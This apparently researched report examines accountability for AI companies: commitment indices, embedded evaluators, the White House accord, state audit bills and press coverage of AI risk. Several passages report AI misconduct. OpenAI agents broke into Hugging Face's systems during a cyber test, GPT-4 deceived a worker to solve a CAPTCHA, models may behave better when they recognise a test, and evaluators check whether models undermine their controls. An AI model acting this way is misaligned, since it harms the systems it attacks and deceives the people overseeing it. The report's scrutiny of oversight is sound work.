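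A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that a company broke its promise. How strongly a zero suggests a broken promise depends on what was promised. A company may keep quiet about how it guards its weights because the details would help a thief. That reason does not apply to a reward scheme, because outsiders cannot respond to a scheme they don't know about. The companies' 92% average for marking AI-generated images and audio also overstates what they did, since many got full marks only because they made no such products.

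The commitments' vagueness also made them hard to score. Companies had promised, for example, to work on "protecting children" without stating what that would involve. Meta got the point for its partnerships with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. The two researchers agreed on 76% of their initial answers, compared with about half expected if each had answered "yes" at random 53% of the time.

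The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership itself helped them earn only one of the 30 points, worth about three percentage points. The rest of the gap is more likely to reflect the kind of companies that belong than any effect of the Forum, because its members are large developers of advanced models, with more staff to write reports and more reason to publish them. Wang and colleagues also gave all 16 companies a point for joining a forum for sharing information, because they all belonged to NIST's consortium, but found no evidence that companies gave the government non-public information through it.

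The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, relies more on expert judgement in its AI Safety Index. For the Winter 2025 edition, its staff collected evidence on eight companies from public material and a questionnaire sent to the companies. The evidence covered 35 indicators, including published safety plans, protection for whistleblowers and results on safety tests. Eight independent experts then graded each company in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba all received grades in the D range. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses humans.

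Google DeepMind objected that an earlier edition that year did not take into account all of the company's safety work. Any index that relies mainly on disclosure has this limitation, but a company can correct the omission by answering the questionnaire in detail. A stronger objection is that the institute has called for a pause in developing the most powerful systems, so it is not neutral about the companies it grades. Independent graders and published evidence reduce that problem, since a reader who distrusts the institute can look at the evidence and give a different grade. Neither the institute nor Wang and colleagues could inspect the companies' private records, and the only penalty for a poor grade is embarrassment.

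### Who investigated the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let three outsiders examine what its agents had done: two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, who worked under a contract with METR. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they spent a total of six days at OpenAI and covered events from 26 June to 13 July.

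noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a post on a company blog, reports that OpenAI did not pay for the work. Working without pay removes one reason for an evaluator to please OpenAI. Another remains if the evaluator wants to study OpenAI's next model, because it needs OpenAI to invite it back.

The investigators published their report on 26 August, the same day that OpenAI published its own. They stated at the top that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Other assessors could easily copy this useful practice, because readers normally cannot tell whether a redaction protects security details or hides wrongdoing. But the statement covers only what the investigators saw and could not print, not what OpenAI never showed them. Forlini (2026) summarised the reports for *Fortune* in *OpenAI, independent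 firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, with a headline offering an account of what OpenAI had still not disclosed.

METR later said, as The Decoder reported, that a thorough investigation would require running all the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, investigators would also be able to remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. Three people could do little of this in six days. METR's report, which had the word "brief" in its title, was valuable as a quick, independent account of what had happened, but it was too limited to check whether OpenAI had fixed the cause.

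### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Most outside testing used to begin shortly before a model's release. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this was too late. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on how a company monitors its models, which nobody can learn by testing the finished model. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

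The proposed remedy was to put outside evaluators inside the companies, where they could watch models being trained and talk to the staff doing the work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised this on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same pledge.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work with access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have desks, company computers and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. They cannot see some information, such as customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers and model designs, though Anthropic may share model designs when there is a strong reason. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's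 approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it considers them excessive.

METR's terms with Anthropic compare well with GNI's. A GNI assessor writes a confidential report, and the public sees only a one-line verdict, while METR writes for the public. METR's right to complain about redactions is particularly useful because the press can then report an attempt to hide something. However, GNI's assessors work from a fixed list of questions and its board must reach a decision, whereas Anthropic could receive a damning report from METR and change nothing.

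Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank does not invite its examiners and cannot send them away. Examiners can also order a bank to change what it does.

Anthropic's choice of Accenture as another evaluator is harder to defend. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet it pays Accenture directly for the evaluation, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture is so large that Anthropic's fee may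 matter little to it, but the people who run the joint business are unlikely to welcome a critical report.

OpenAI took a month longer and granted less. On 16 November, it named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and gave each a limited task.

| Company | Assessor | What it examines | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff with access similar to employees'; METR publishes without a company veto |
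| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them | Six staff for four months; access limited to agreed claims, models and periods |
| OpenAI | Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour after training | Staff on site for six weeks |
| OpenAI | METR | Models' behaviour, and OpenAI's monitoring, in its largest reinforcement-learning run | Two separate assessments |
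| OpenAI | Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish findings |

The terms for Apollo limit what it can see and publish. OpenAI can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, or because providing it is technically infeasible, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unflattering. Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but may speak only to those OpenAI selects. Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can restrict the supporting evidence it includes, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relayed a TechCrunch report.

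Because of that last restriction, if Apollo concluded that a model had tried to disable its monitoring and OpenAI denied it, readers couldn't tell who was right. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers will at least know how much it could check. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes this right as an essential part of the agreement.

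Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of Altman's pledge because it did not give them an employee's access. He also noted that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. His criticism is correct on the published terms, but the narrower design may still be useful. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommended that evaluators test specific safety claims by the developer, and a team of six with four months may achieve more by testing a few claims thoroughly than by investigating a large company broadly. The main drawback is that OpenAI has a say in which claims the assessors test.

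Access also depends on whether employees feel free to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. But employees who think Balesni may be right might not volunteer information, even when the contract with the evaluators allows it. OpenAI's protocols for the assessments cover discussions with employees, and the company could use them to promise that it will not retaliate against anyone for answering an assessor's question honestly.

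Neither company has settled who will pay for this work when it grows. METR, Apollo and their peers are tiny compared with the companies they study. If the companies pay them directly, they will have the same conflict of interest as GNI's assessors. Philanthropists can fund a pilot, but perhaps not permanent teams at half a dozen companies. The companies could instead pay into a common fund whose trustees choose each company's assessor, so that no company could punish a critic by withdrawing its fee. A multi-stakeholder body would be well suited to run such a fund, provided that the companies did not control its board.

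### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, together with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

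The signatories accepted four "layers of controls and audits". The text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, commits each company to:

- run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including that they do not hack into systems
- empower an internal team to make sure that the controls work
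- engage an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the same thing
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the work and receive the reports

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices, and accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reported that the accord also names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore hire a different auditor to apply a different test, and an official who reads two favourable reports will not know whether their results are comparable.

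The promises became more precise on 3 December, when the companies met members of the administration's AI task force. According to a White House statement quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company will set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026 to monitor the safety of its models. By then, the companies will also announce how they plan to put their internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, they are to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls and "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

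Because the promises have deadlines, outsiders can tell when a company has done nothing. On 1 January, a reporter can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be informative. But the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards. Auditors normally compare a company's conduct with an existing standard, so those hired in December may have little to measure at first. The standards are also internal, so a company can choose ones it already meets.

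The largest gap is that none of the accord's four layers requires a company to show its auditors' findings to the public or the government. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. Directors who learn of a serious fault can order management to correct it, but outsiders would see only that an audit had taken place. The companies could close the gap without a new law by publishing a summary that the auditor has approved, along with a statement about redactions like the one METR used.

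Although nobody can enforce the accord directly, a company that broke it might still face legal trouble. The Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive consumers, and a company that announced an audit and never commissioned one would be easier to pursue than one that had only promised to be responsible. Outsiders therefore have a reason to press for exact wording in the accord.

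### Audits in state law

Legislators in California and Illinois have tried to supply the parts that voluntary checks lack. Three bills take different approaches.

California's Senate Bill 813 closely resembles the private certification scheme that Ball proposed. As drafted in 2025, it would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers, based on the organisations' expertise, plans for reducing serious risks and independence from the industry. As in Ball's plan, certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers some protection in lawsuits, in this case those over injury or damage caused by their models. Developers could have lost their certificates if they fell short, as could certifiers their designation if they were no longer independent.

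The sanction under this bill is the withdrawal of a benefit, so it works only on companies that want the benefit. A laboratory that expects few lawsuits could ignore the scheme. For others, the cost of losing the certificate would depend on how likely they are to be sued. If a developer expects lawsuits to cost it $50 million a year and a certificate would halve that, losing the certificate would cost it $25 million a year. Certifiers would know that the developer would gladly pay them a few million dollars to avoid that loss.

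California's Assembly Bill 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out certain audits and to follow rules on conflicts of interest. The public could submit complaints about them through the agency's website. The White House accord does not stop anyone from calling themselves an AI auditor, a problem the bill addresses. But the register would not require developers to submit to audits, and enrolled auditors could still earn their living from the companies they examine.

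Illinois's Senate Bill 315 legally requires the largest developers to undergo outside audits. This removes the main weakness of the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI, which the companies can end when the checks become uncomfortable. But the requirement does not guarantee a demanding audit. If companies may choose their own auditors, competition among auditors could lead to the "race to the bottom" that Ball feared. Illinois could limit this by requiring companies to change auditors every few years, or by having a state official choose the auditor at the company's expense.

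A legal duty also needs a penalty that a large company will notice. California's Senate Bill 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and follow them, sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a laboratory would gain $100 million by skipping a month of promised tests, a $1 million fine would not deter it, even if it were certain to be caught. It would have more to fear from what could follow an official finding of a violation, such as cancelled contracts or lawsuits from people its model had harmed.

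## The press and the charge of hype

Reporters find an AI company's claims about its models hardest to judge when the company describes its own product as dangerous. The public needs to hear the warning if it is true, but the warning also promotes the product to customers by making it sound powerful. Safety bodies that these companies fund face a similar suspicion of hype.

### Why critics call the warnings hype

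In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that depends on and adds to the hype around the technology it attacks. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on AI that cannot do what its sellers claim, applies the idea to US Senator Jeff Merkley, who worried that governments could use emotion-recognition software to pick dissidents out of a crowd with great accuracy. But people show the same emotion in different ways, so the software may not be able to read emotions at all. By assuming that it worked, Merkley repeated the vendors' main claim, which could help them sell the software to employers.

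Merkley had nothing to sell, but critics also suspect the companies of using fear as advertising. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) examines a popular story in which GPT-4 got a gig worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out software) by pretending to be a person with poor eyesight. OpenAI told the story in the model's system card, a document about its training and failings, but left out the testers' prompts and interventions. Companies publish these cards voluntarily, and the magazine suggests that a frightening one may be "the best advertising money can't buy". *Existential alarms about AI and longtermism* (2023), a blog post, quotes a 2023 column in which Brian Merchant of the *Los Angeles Times* argues that OpenAI needed large corporate contracts, and that executives who expect AI to upend their industry have a reason to sign one.

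Critics also complain that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harm that AI already does. After an open letter in 2023 called for a pause in training the most powerful models, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan accepted that long-term risks were valid concerns but wrote that people had "strategically deployed" them "to divert attention from present harms", according to Techdirt. Hanna and Bender's *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction* says research and policy should focus on stopping people from using the technology to hurt others. The National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* reports a related complaint from Vinsel that academic critics study the latest hyped inventions instead of the technologies that cause most harm now.

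The third complaint is that fear of AI favours large companies. An opinion article in Undark argued that talk of extinction raises the status of insiders and suggests rules they would like. CMSWire's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* added that such talk could stifle open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. Suppose a licence to train large models costs $5 million a year in tests and paperwork. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion a year, but half the revenue of a start-up with $10 million.

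### What the people giving the warnings reply

Some of the warnings are much older than the products. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might eventually take control, when nobody had an AI system to sell. Sam Altman described superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival in February 2015, months before he helped to found OpenAI. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) defends Elon Musk on similar grounds, because he gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before critics accused him of warning about AI to increase sales. But the gift would need to predate his commercial interest, not just the accusation, and Tesla was already selling cars with driver-assistance software when he made it. An early warning also doesn't show why someone repeats it years later, after founding an AI company.

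Other warnings come from people with no AI company to promote. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. But nonprofits have interests too. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich told VentureBeat that groups warning of extinction raise money by convincing donors that the risk is real. He didn't question their sincerity, and he pointed out that researchers like him win grants by promising that AI will bring benefits.

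A few people have risked their own money to warn about AI, which makes it less likely that their warnings are publicity. When Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said that it would not take them.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim about distraction in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. People who had just read dramatic warnings were still highly concerned about present problems. Gilardi concluded that the public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", according to the University of Zurich. This is good evidence about readers, but it doesn't settle whether such warnings draw attention or money away from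 present problems in a legislature that has time for only two hearings on AI, or in a foundation with a fixed budget.

Whether fear of AI favours large companies depends on the rules it leads to. California's Senate Bill 53 places its heaviest duties only on developers with revenue above $500 million, so it would cost the start-up in the example far less than a licence required of every developer. When a company warns about AI, a reporter can therefore ask which rules the company supports and where it spends its political money.

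### How a reporter could test a warning

Whether a warning is sincere and whether it is true are separate questions. Advance predictions and independent replication mainly help a reporter judge whether the danger is real. The reporter can learn more about the motive from whether those giving the warning have lost revenue or disclosed unflattering results.

A prediction is useful only if it could turn out wrong, so "by next June, criminals will have used a model like this to shut down a hospital" is more useful than "criminals could misuse this model." To replicate a finding, someone outside the company must repeat the central test and be free to publish a different result.

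Lost revenue is harder to judge, because publicity also brings in money. Suppose a company could earn $100 million a month from a new model but holds it back for three months, giving up $300 million. If the warning attracts customers who later spend an extra $50 million, the company still loses $250 million. But if it also sells restricted access to a few large customers for $280 million during those months, the delay leaves it $30 million better off.

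Reporters also need to be careful about which results they treat as unflattering. A company that says its model is good at hacking is both admitting a danger and boasting. Admitting that a cheaper rival performs equally well, or that the misuse feared last year never happened, doesn't promote the model in this way.

### GPT-2 and the debate on publication norms

OpenAI set off the first large public argument of this kind in February 2019. It announced GPT-2, a model that generated unusually fluent text, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one for fake news, spam and impersonation. Journalists asked in headlines whether the model was too dangerous to release. Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking press attention and complained that they couldn't check its claims without the full model. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and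 the full one in November.

OpenAI had named several kinds of misuse in advance but given no dates or quantities, so its prediction was hard to test. It reported that by November it had found no strong evidence of misuse. It also published results from researchers at Cornell University, who asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and the version released in August scored 6.72. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing both findings, because they made its original caution look excessive.

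In August 2019, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own version of the full GPT-2 model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. This confirmed that others could soon build such a model, but it also meant that withholding GPT-2 could delay access to one by only a few months.

OpenAI gave up little by delaying the release of GPT-2, because it was not selling the model. It was still a nonprofit when it made the announcement, though it created a for-profit arm the next month and received a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in July. Nobody has shown that the publicity helped bring in that money. The disclosures fit a sincere overestimate of the danger better than a publicity stunt, but the episode is weak evidence either way because OpenAI gave up so little.

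The Partnership on AI joined the debate within weeks. It and OpenAI brought researchers together to discuss when a laboratory should withhold its work. The Partnership then ran a longer project on publication norms and issued six recommendations in 2021. It asked researchers to disclose more in their papers about possible harms, laboratory managers to review those harms earlier, and conferences to consider them when choosing papers. This moved the debate from one company's motives to how every laboratory should publish its research.

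However, the recommendations came two years too late to help a reporter covering GPT-2. They also came after NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began asking authors in 2020 for statements on the wider effects of their work. Because OpenAI was a member of the Partnership, the Partnership was a useful place for the discussion but a poor judge of whether OpenAI had exaggerated.

### Independent tests of Claude Mythos Preview

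Seven years later, reporters had more evidence. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company suggested that the model's hacking skills made it too dangerous for public release and called on large technology companies to help contain the risk, as Tom Quinn reported for the technology site Digit. The UK's AI Security Institute had early access to the model. It could compare the model with earlier ones because it had been running the same cyber tests since 2023, according to *That Mythos moment*, a briefing by the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

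The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. In the first, a model had to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the Institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16.

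Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate, since three successes would be unsurprising at any true success rate between about 7% and 65%. In a second simulation, the model failed to complete an attack on industrial equipment. Neither simulated network had active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The Institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to their networks, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

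Two technology sites reported this very differently. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* stressed the completed attack, although the word "unprecedented" does not appear in the Institute's post. Quinn stressed the missing defenders and wrote that "the jury is still out" on the threat. Each reporter emphasized something true. A testing body can't prevent one-sided coverage, but it can make it less likely by putting the main limitation in the same sentence as the main result, where a busy reporter will copy both.

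The Institute's tests are strong evidence that Anthropic was describing a real ability, though they don't confirm the larger claim that releasing the model to the public would be unsafe. Later results also support the warning. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version passed every one of the Institute's attack simulations. In November 2025 the Institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both exceeded even the faster trend. The GPT-5.5 result is particularly useful because Anthropic's marketing cannot explain a competitor's performance.

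Anthropic's motive is harder to establish. It gave up sales to the general public, but exclusivity can also make a product more attractive to large customers, and outsiders lack the figures to tell which effect was larger. They no longer need to know its motive to decide whether to patch their systems.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Independent testers can check an ordinary boast in the same way. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, the minimal software it uses to test every company's models. Astra scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's earlier reasoning and condensing long conversations.

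The higher score spread widely, often beside a score of 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol had earned that score with the Standard harness, so the fair comparison was 62.7% against 7.8%, which is an eightfold improvement rather than a nearly thirteenfold one. The Next Web traced the error in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and admitted that it had made the same mistake. Reporters could have avoided it on the day, since both scores were in ARC Prize's published table. Buntz (2026) put them in the right order in his headline, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

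OpenAI had a reasonable case for the higher figure. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published that July, had argued that the official software understated what Sol could do. Any developer can turn on the features OpenAI used, so the 99.9% score is informative for a customer who plans to use them. The 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with a rival's model. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score for this reason.

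The foundation called Astra a major advance but added that it was "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can learn any skill a person can). On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI quoted ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt calling it "the best model we've ever tested". An outside tester can't stop a company from quoting only the praise, but it can publish its own account so that reporters can see what the company left out.

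OpenAI also changed some of its figures after the launch. The Next Web reported that Emily Forlini of *Fortune* compared archived copies of the announcement and found five altered results. Astra's rate of invented answers went from 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2%. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel AI told her that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies explain any change to a published figure. A body like the Frontier Model Forum could easily ask its members to adopt that rule.

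### The International AI Safety Report

A reporter covering AI risk in general needs more than one model's test results. The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the first AI summit in 2023, reviews the scientific evidence. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, published in February 2026. Governments and international organisations nominate an advisory panel, but the writers decide what the report includes.

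The contributors' names and employers are public, so a reader who suspects bias can look for it. The report also states where experts disagree. On jobs, for example, it describes little sign that AI has reduced overall employment, but some evidence of weaker demand for junior workers in occupations exposed to AI. Some economists, it adds, expect new jobs to replace those that AI eliminates, while others expect a lasting fall in employment and wages. A journalist can quote that passage without taking a side, and a company would struggle to use it as an advertisement.

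The writers separate documented harms, such as fraud with cloned voices, from dangers with only indirect or thin evidence. They grade evidence more loosely than the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which attaches fixed terms such as "high confidence" to individual findings. A similar scale would help reporters who have an hour to find out which claims are solid, but it might also lead to long arguments over labels in a field where the evidence changes every few months. The 2026 edition came out two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it could not cover one of the year's most important cyber results. The team tries to reduce this problem with shorter updates between editions.

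Press coverage of the 2026 edition focused on simpler stories than the report's balance of evidence. *The Guardian* listed seven takeaways, with deepfakes and AI companions in the headline. *Time* reported that the United States had declined to back the report after supporting the previous one. This was important diplomatic news, because a scientific assessment loses some of its influence without support from the government of the leading AI companies' home country. But neither article gave much space to how sure the experts were. The chair can explain that uncertainty carefully to reporters, but editors still decide how prominently to cover it.

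### Whom reporters quote

Research on news coverage gives the hype charge some support, because companies supply much of what reporters print. *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), from the Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford, examined eight months of coverage in six British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles concerned the industry's products, initiatives or announcements, according to the institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. Industry provided 33% of the sources, almost twice the share from academia.

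The imbalance persisted after ChatGPT made AI a major news subject. In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) analysed a sample of *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024. She found that 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology, as did 61% of the people mentioned. Of those mentioned, 3.5% came from civil society. She also found that reporters tended to call company employees "experts" and to present academics and campaigners as sceptics. She did not give the number of articles, and three months at one newspaper is a narrow base.

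A much larger study suggests the same thing. García-García, Chaqués-Bonafont and Fernández-i-Marín (2026), in *Supplementary Materials for 'Echoes of influence'*, describe using a language model to identify every organisation named in 37,954 articles that eight newspapers in Italy, Spain, Britain and the United States published between 2018 and 2024. Businesses and other economic actors appeared in about 85% of the articles. British and American newspapers gave more space to nonprofits, academics and unions, mainly because they ran more stories with several sources.

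These counts show who gets space, but not whether the reporter believed them, since a hostile article about OpenAI also has to name OpenAI. They do suggest that a safety body could be more useful to the press if it didn't send a company executive to every interview, because the coverage already has a surplus of company voices. It could instead offer a member from a consumer group or a union, and let that person disagree with the companies in public.

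Reporters' choice of topics gives less support to the claim that fear of extinction has crowded out present harms. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. With the help of a language model, they found 12,385 that reported harm from AI and sorted the harms into seven types. An article could report several types. The table gives the percentage of each country's articles that covered each of four types.

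| Type of harm | US | UK | Australia | India | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental | 37.3 | 36.8 | 34.5 | 28.9 | 25.1 | 44.6 |
| Malicious use | 31.1 | 38.0 | 38.6 | 34.5 | 34.9 | 32.5 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2 | 21.2 | 20.5 | 15.5 | 25.9 | 24.2 |
| Misinformation | 19.5 | 18.4 | 21.9 | 16.4 | 15.4 | 18.9 |

A separate category, for failures and limitations of AI systems, appeared in 20.0% of the American articles. This category covers ordinary unreliability as well as loss of human control, so extinction must have featured in fewer articles. The researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had identified. Many of the rest were behind paywalls, where some of the most detailed reporting appears.

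American outlets also described the same type of danger differently depending on their politics. Allaham and colleagues found that left-leaning outlets covering AI's failures and limitations wrote about weak safeguards, while right-leaning ones wrote about catastrophe. In coverage of malicious use, right-leaning outlets worried about officials making AI "woke", while left-leaning ones worried about extremists spreading propaganda. A safety body that wants to reach both audiences should expect each to interpret its findings in light of the worries it already has.

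### Newsrooms as members and grant recipients

Some news organisations belong to the bodies that their reporters cover. The Associated Press (AP) and the BBC are partners of the Partnership on AI, whose chair, Jatin Aythora, comes from the BBC. They have good reasons to take part. They handle manipulated images every day, and a body that wrote guidance on synthetic media without news organisations would miss practical problems, such as the weakness of deepfake detectors that a media participant described to Leibowicz.

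Membership would still put a BBC reporter in an awkward position if they found that the Partnership had ignored misconduct by a member company, because the story would embarrass an organisation that a colleague chairs. It helps that Aythora has led the BBC's research and development, which is separate from its newsroom. But readers can't see that separation, so the reporter should mention the connection in the story.

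AP already does something similar for its commercial ties. In 2023 it licensed part of its text archive to OpenAI, and it routinely discloses the agreement in articles about the company. Such deals may matter more than membership in a safety body, because they bring in money that a struggling publisher might not want to lose. A publisher can also have the opposite interest. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright the same year, so its readers have a reason to watch for hostility toward the company.

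Philanthropists pay for some AI reporting. The Omidyar Network, set up by eBay's founder and his wife, has supported AP's coverage of AI. AP discloses this support and states that it alone controls the content. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism trains reporters and places them in newsrooms. Its funders have included Open Philanthropy, a large supporter of AI safety research. Without such money, many newsrooms could not afford someone with the time to read a 200-page technical report, and would depend more on company press releases.

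Sceptics answer that a donor can influence coverage without editing articles. If a foundation worried about extinction pays for ten reporters and nobody pays for ten to cover automated welfare decisions, readers will see more about extinction, even if every story is accurate and fair. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic, so philanthropy and industry are more closely connected than readers would expect from the word "nonprofit".

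This funding has real benefits, but a promise of editorial independence addresses only part of the objection, because it applies to what reporters write and not to which subjects they have time to cover. Donors could let editors choose the topics. Researchers could also use Barakat's method to check for influence, comparing the subjects and sources in grant-funded articles with those in other AI coverage from the same newsrooms.

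## When members' lobbying contradicts the body's message

A company's lobbyists and political donors work outside any safety body it belongs to, often on the same subjects, so the company can endorse a joint statement on safety and oppose a safety law in the same month. Reporters can compare what the company promises about safety with what it asks of legislators.

### Why outsiders treat lobbying as evidence

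An official who notices such a contradiction learns something about the company's intentions, because lobbying, unlike signing a statement, costs money and aims at rules the company would have to obey. The contradiction is no reason to doubt the company's engineers, whose tests for biological risks are as good as before.

This evidence is strongest when a law would require what the company has already promised. Suppose keeping a promise costs $10 million a year, and a bill would make it compulsory and add $1 million a year in paperwork. The bill would cost a company that intends to keep its promise $1 million a year, and one that plans to drop it $11 million. Outsiders who see the company spend $3 million to defeat the bill will suspect that it plans to drop the promise. They could be wrong, because the bill may go further than the promise, or the company may fear fines for honest mistakes.

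A member's contradictory lobbying also hurts the other members. Readers usually can't tell which companies shaped a joint report, so if they distrust one of six contributing companies, they may discount the whole report.

### California's Senate Bill 53

SB 53 requires safety plans, gives large developers 15 days to report critical incidents, and protects whistleblowers. The office of its author, Scott Wiener, wrote on the California Senate website that the bill made existing voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic legally binding.

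Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, the first large AI company to do so, according to the broadcaster KQED. TechNet, an industry group that represents Google, opposed it. TechNet argued that the bill was too broad and that disclosure could expose trade secrets or worsen security weaknesses, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025).

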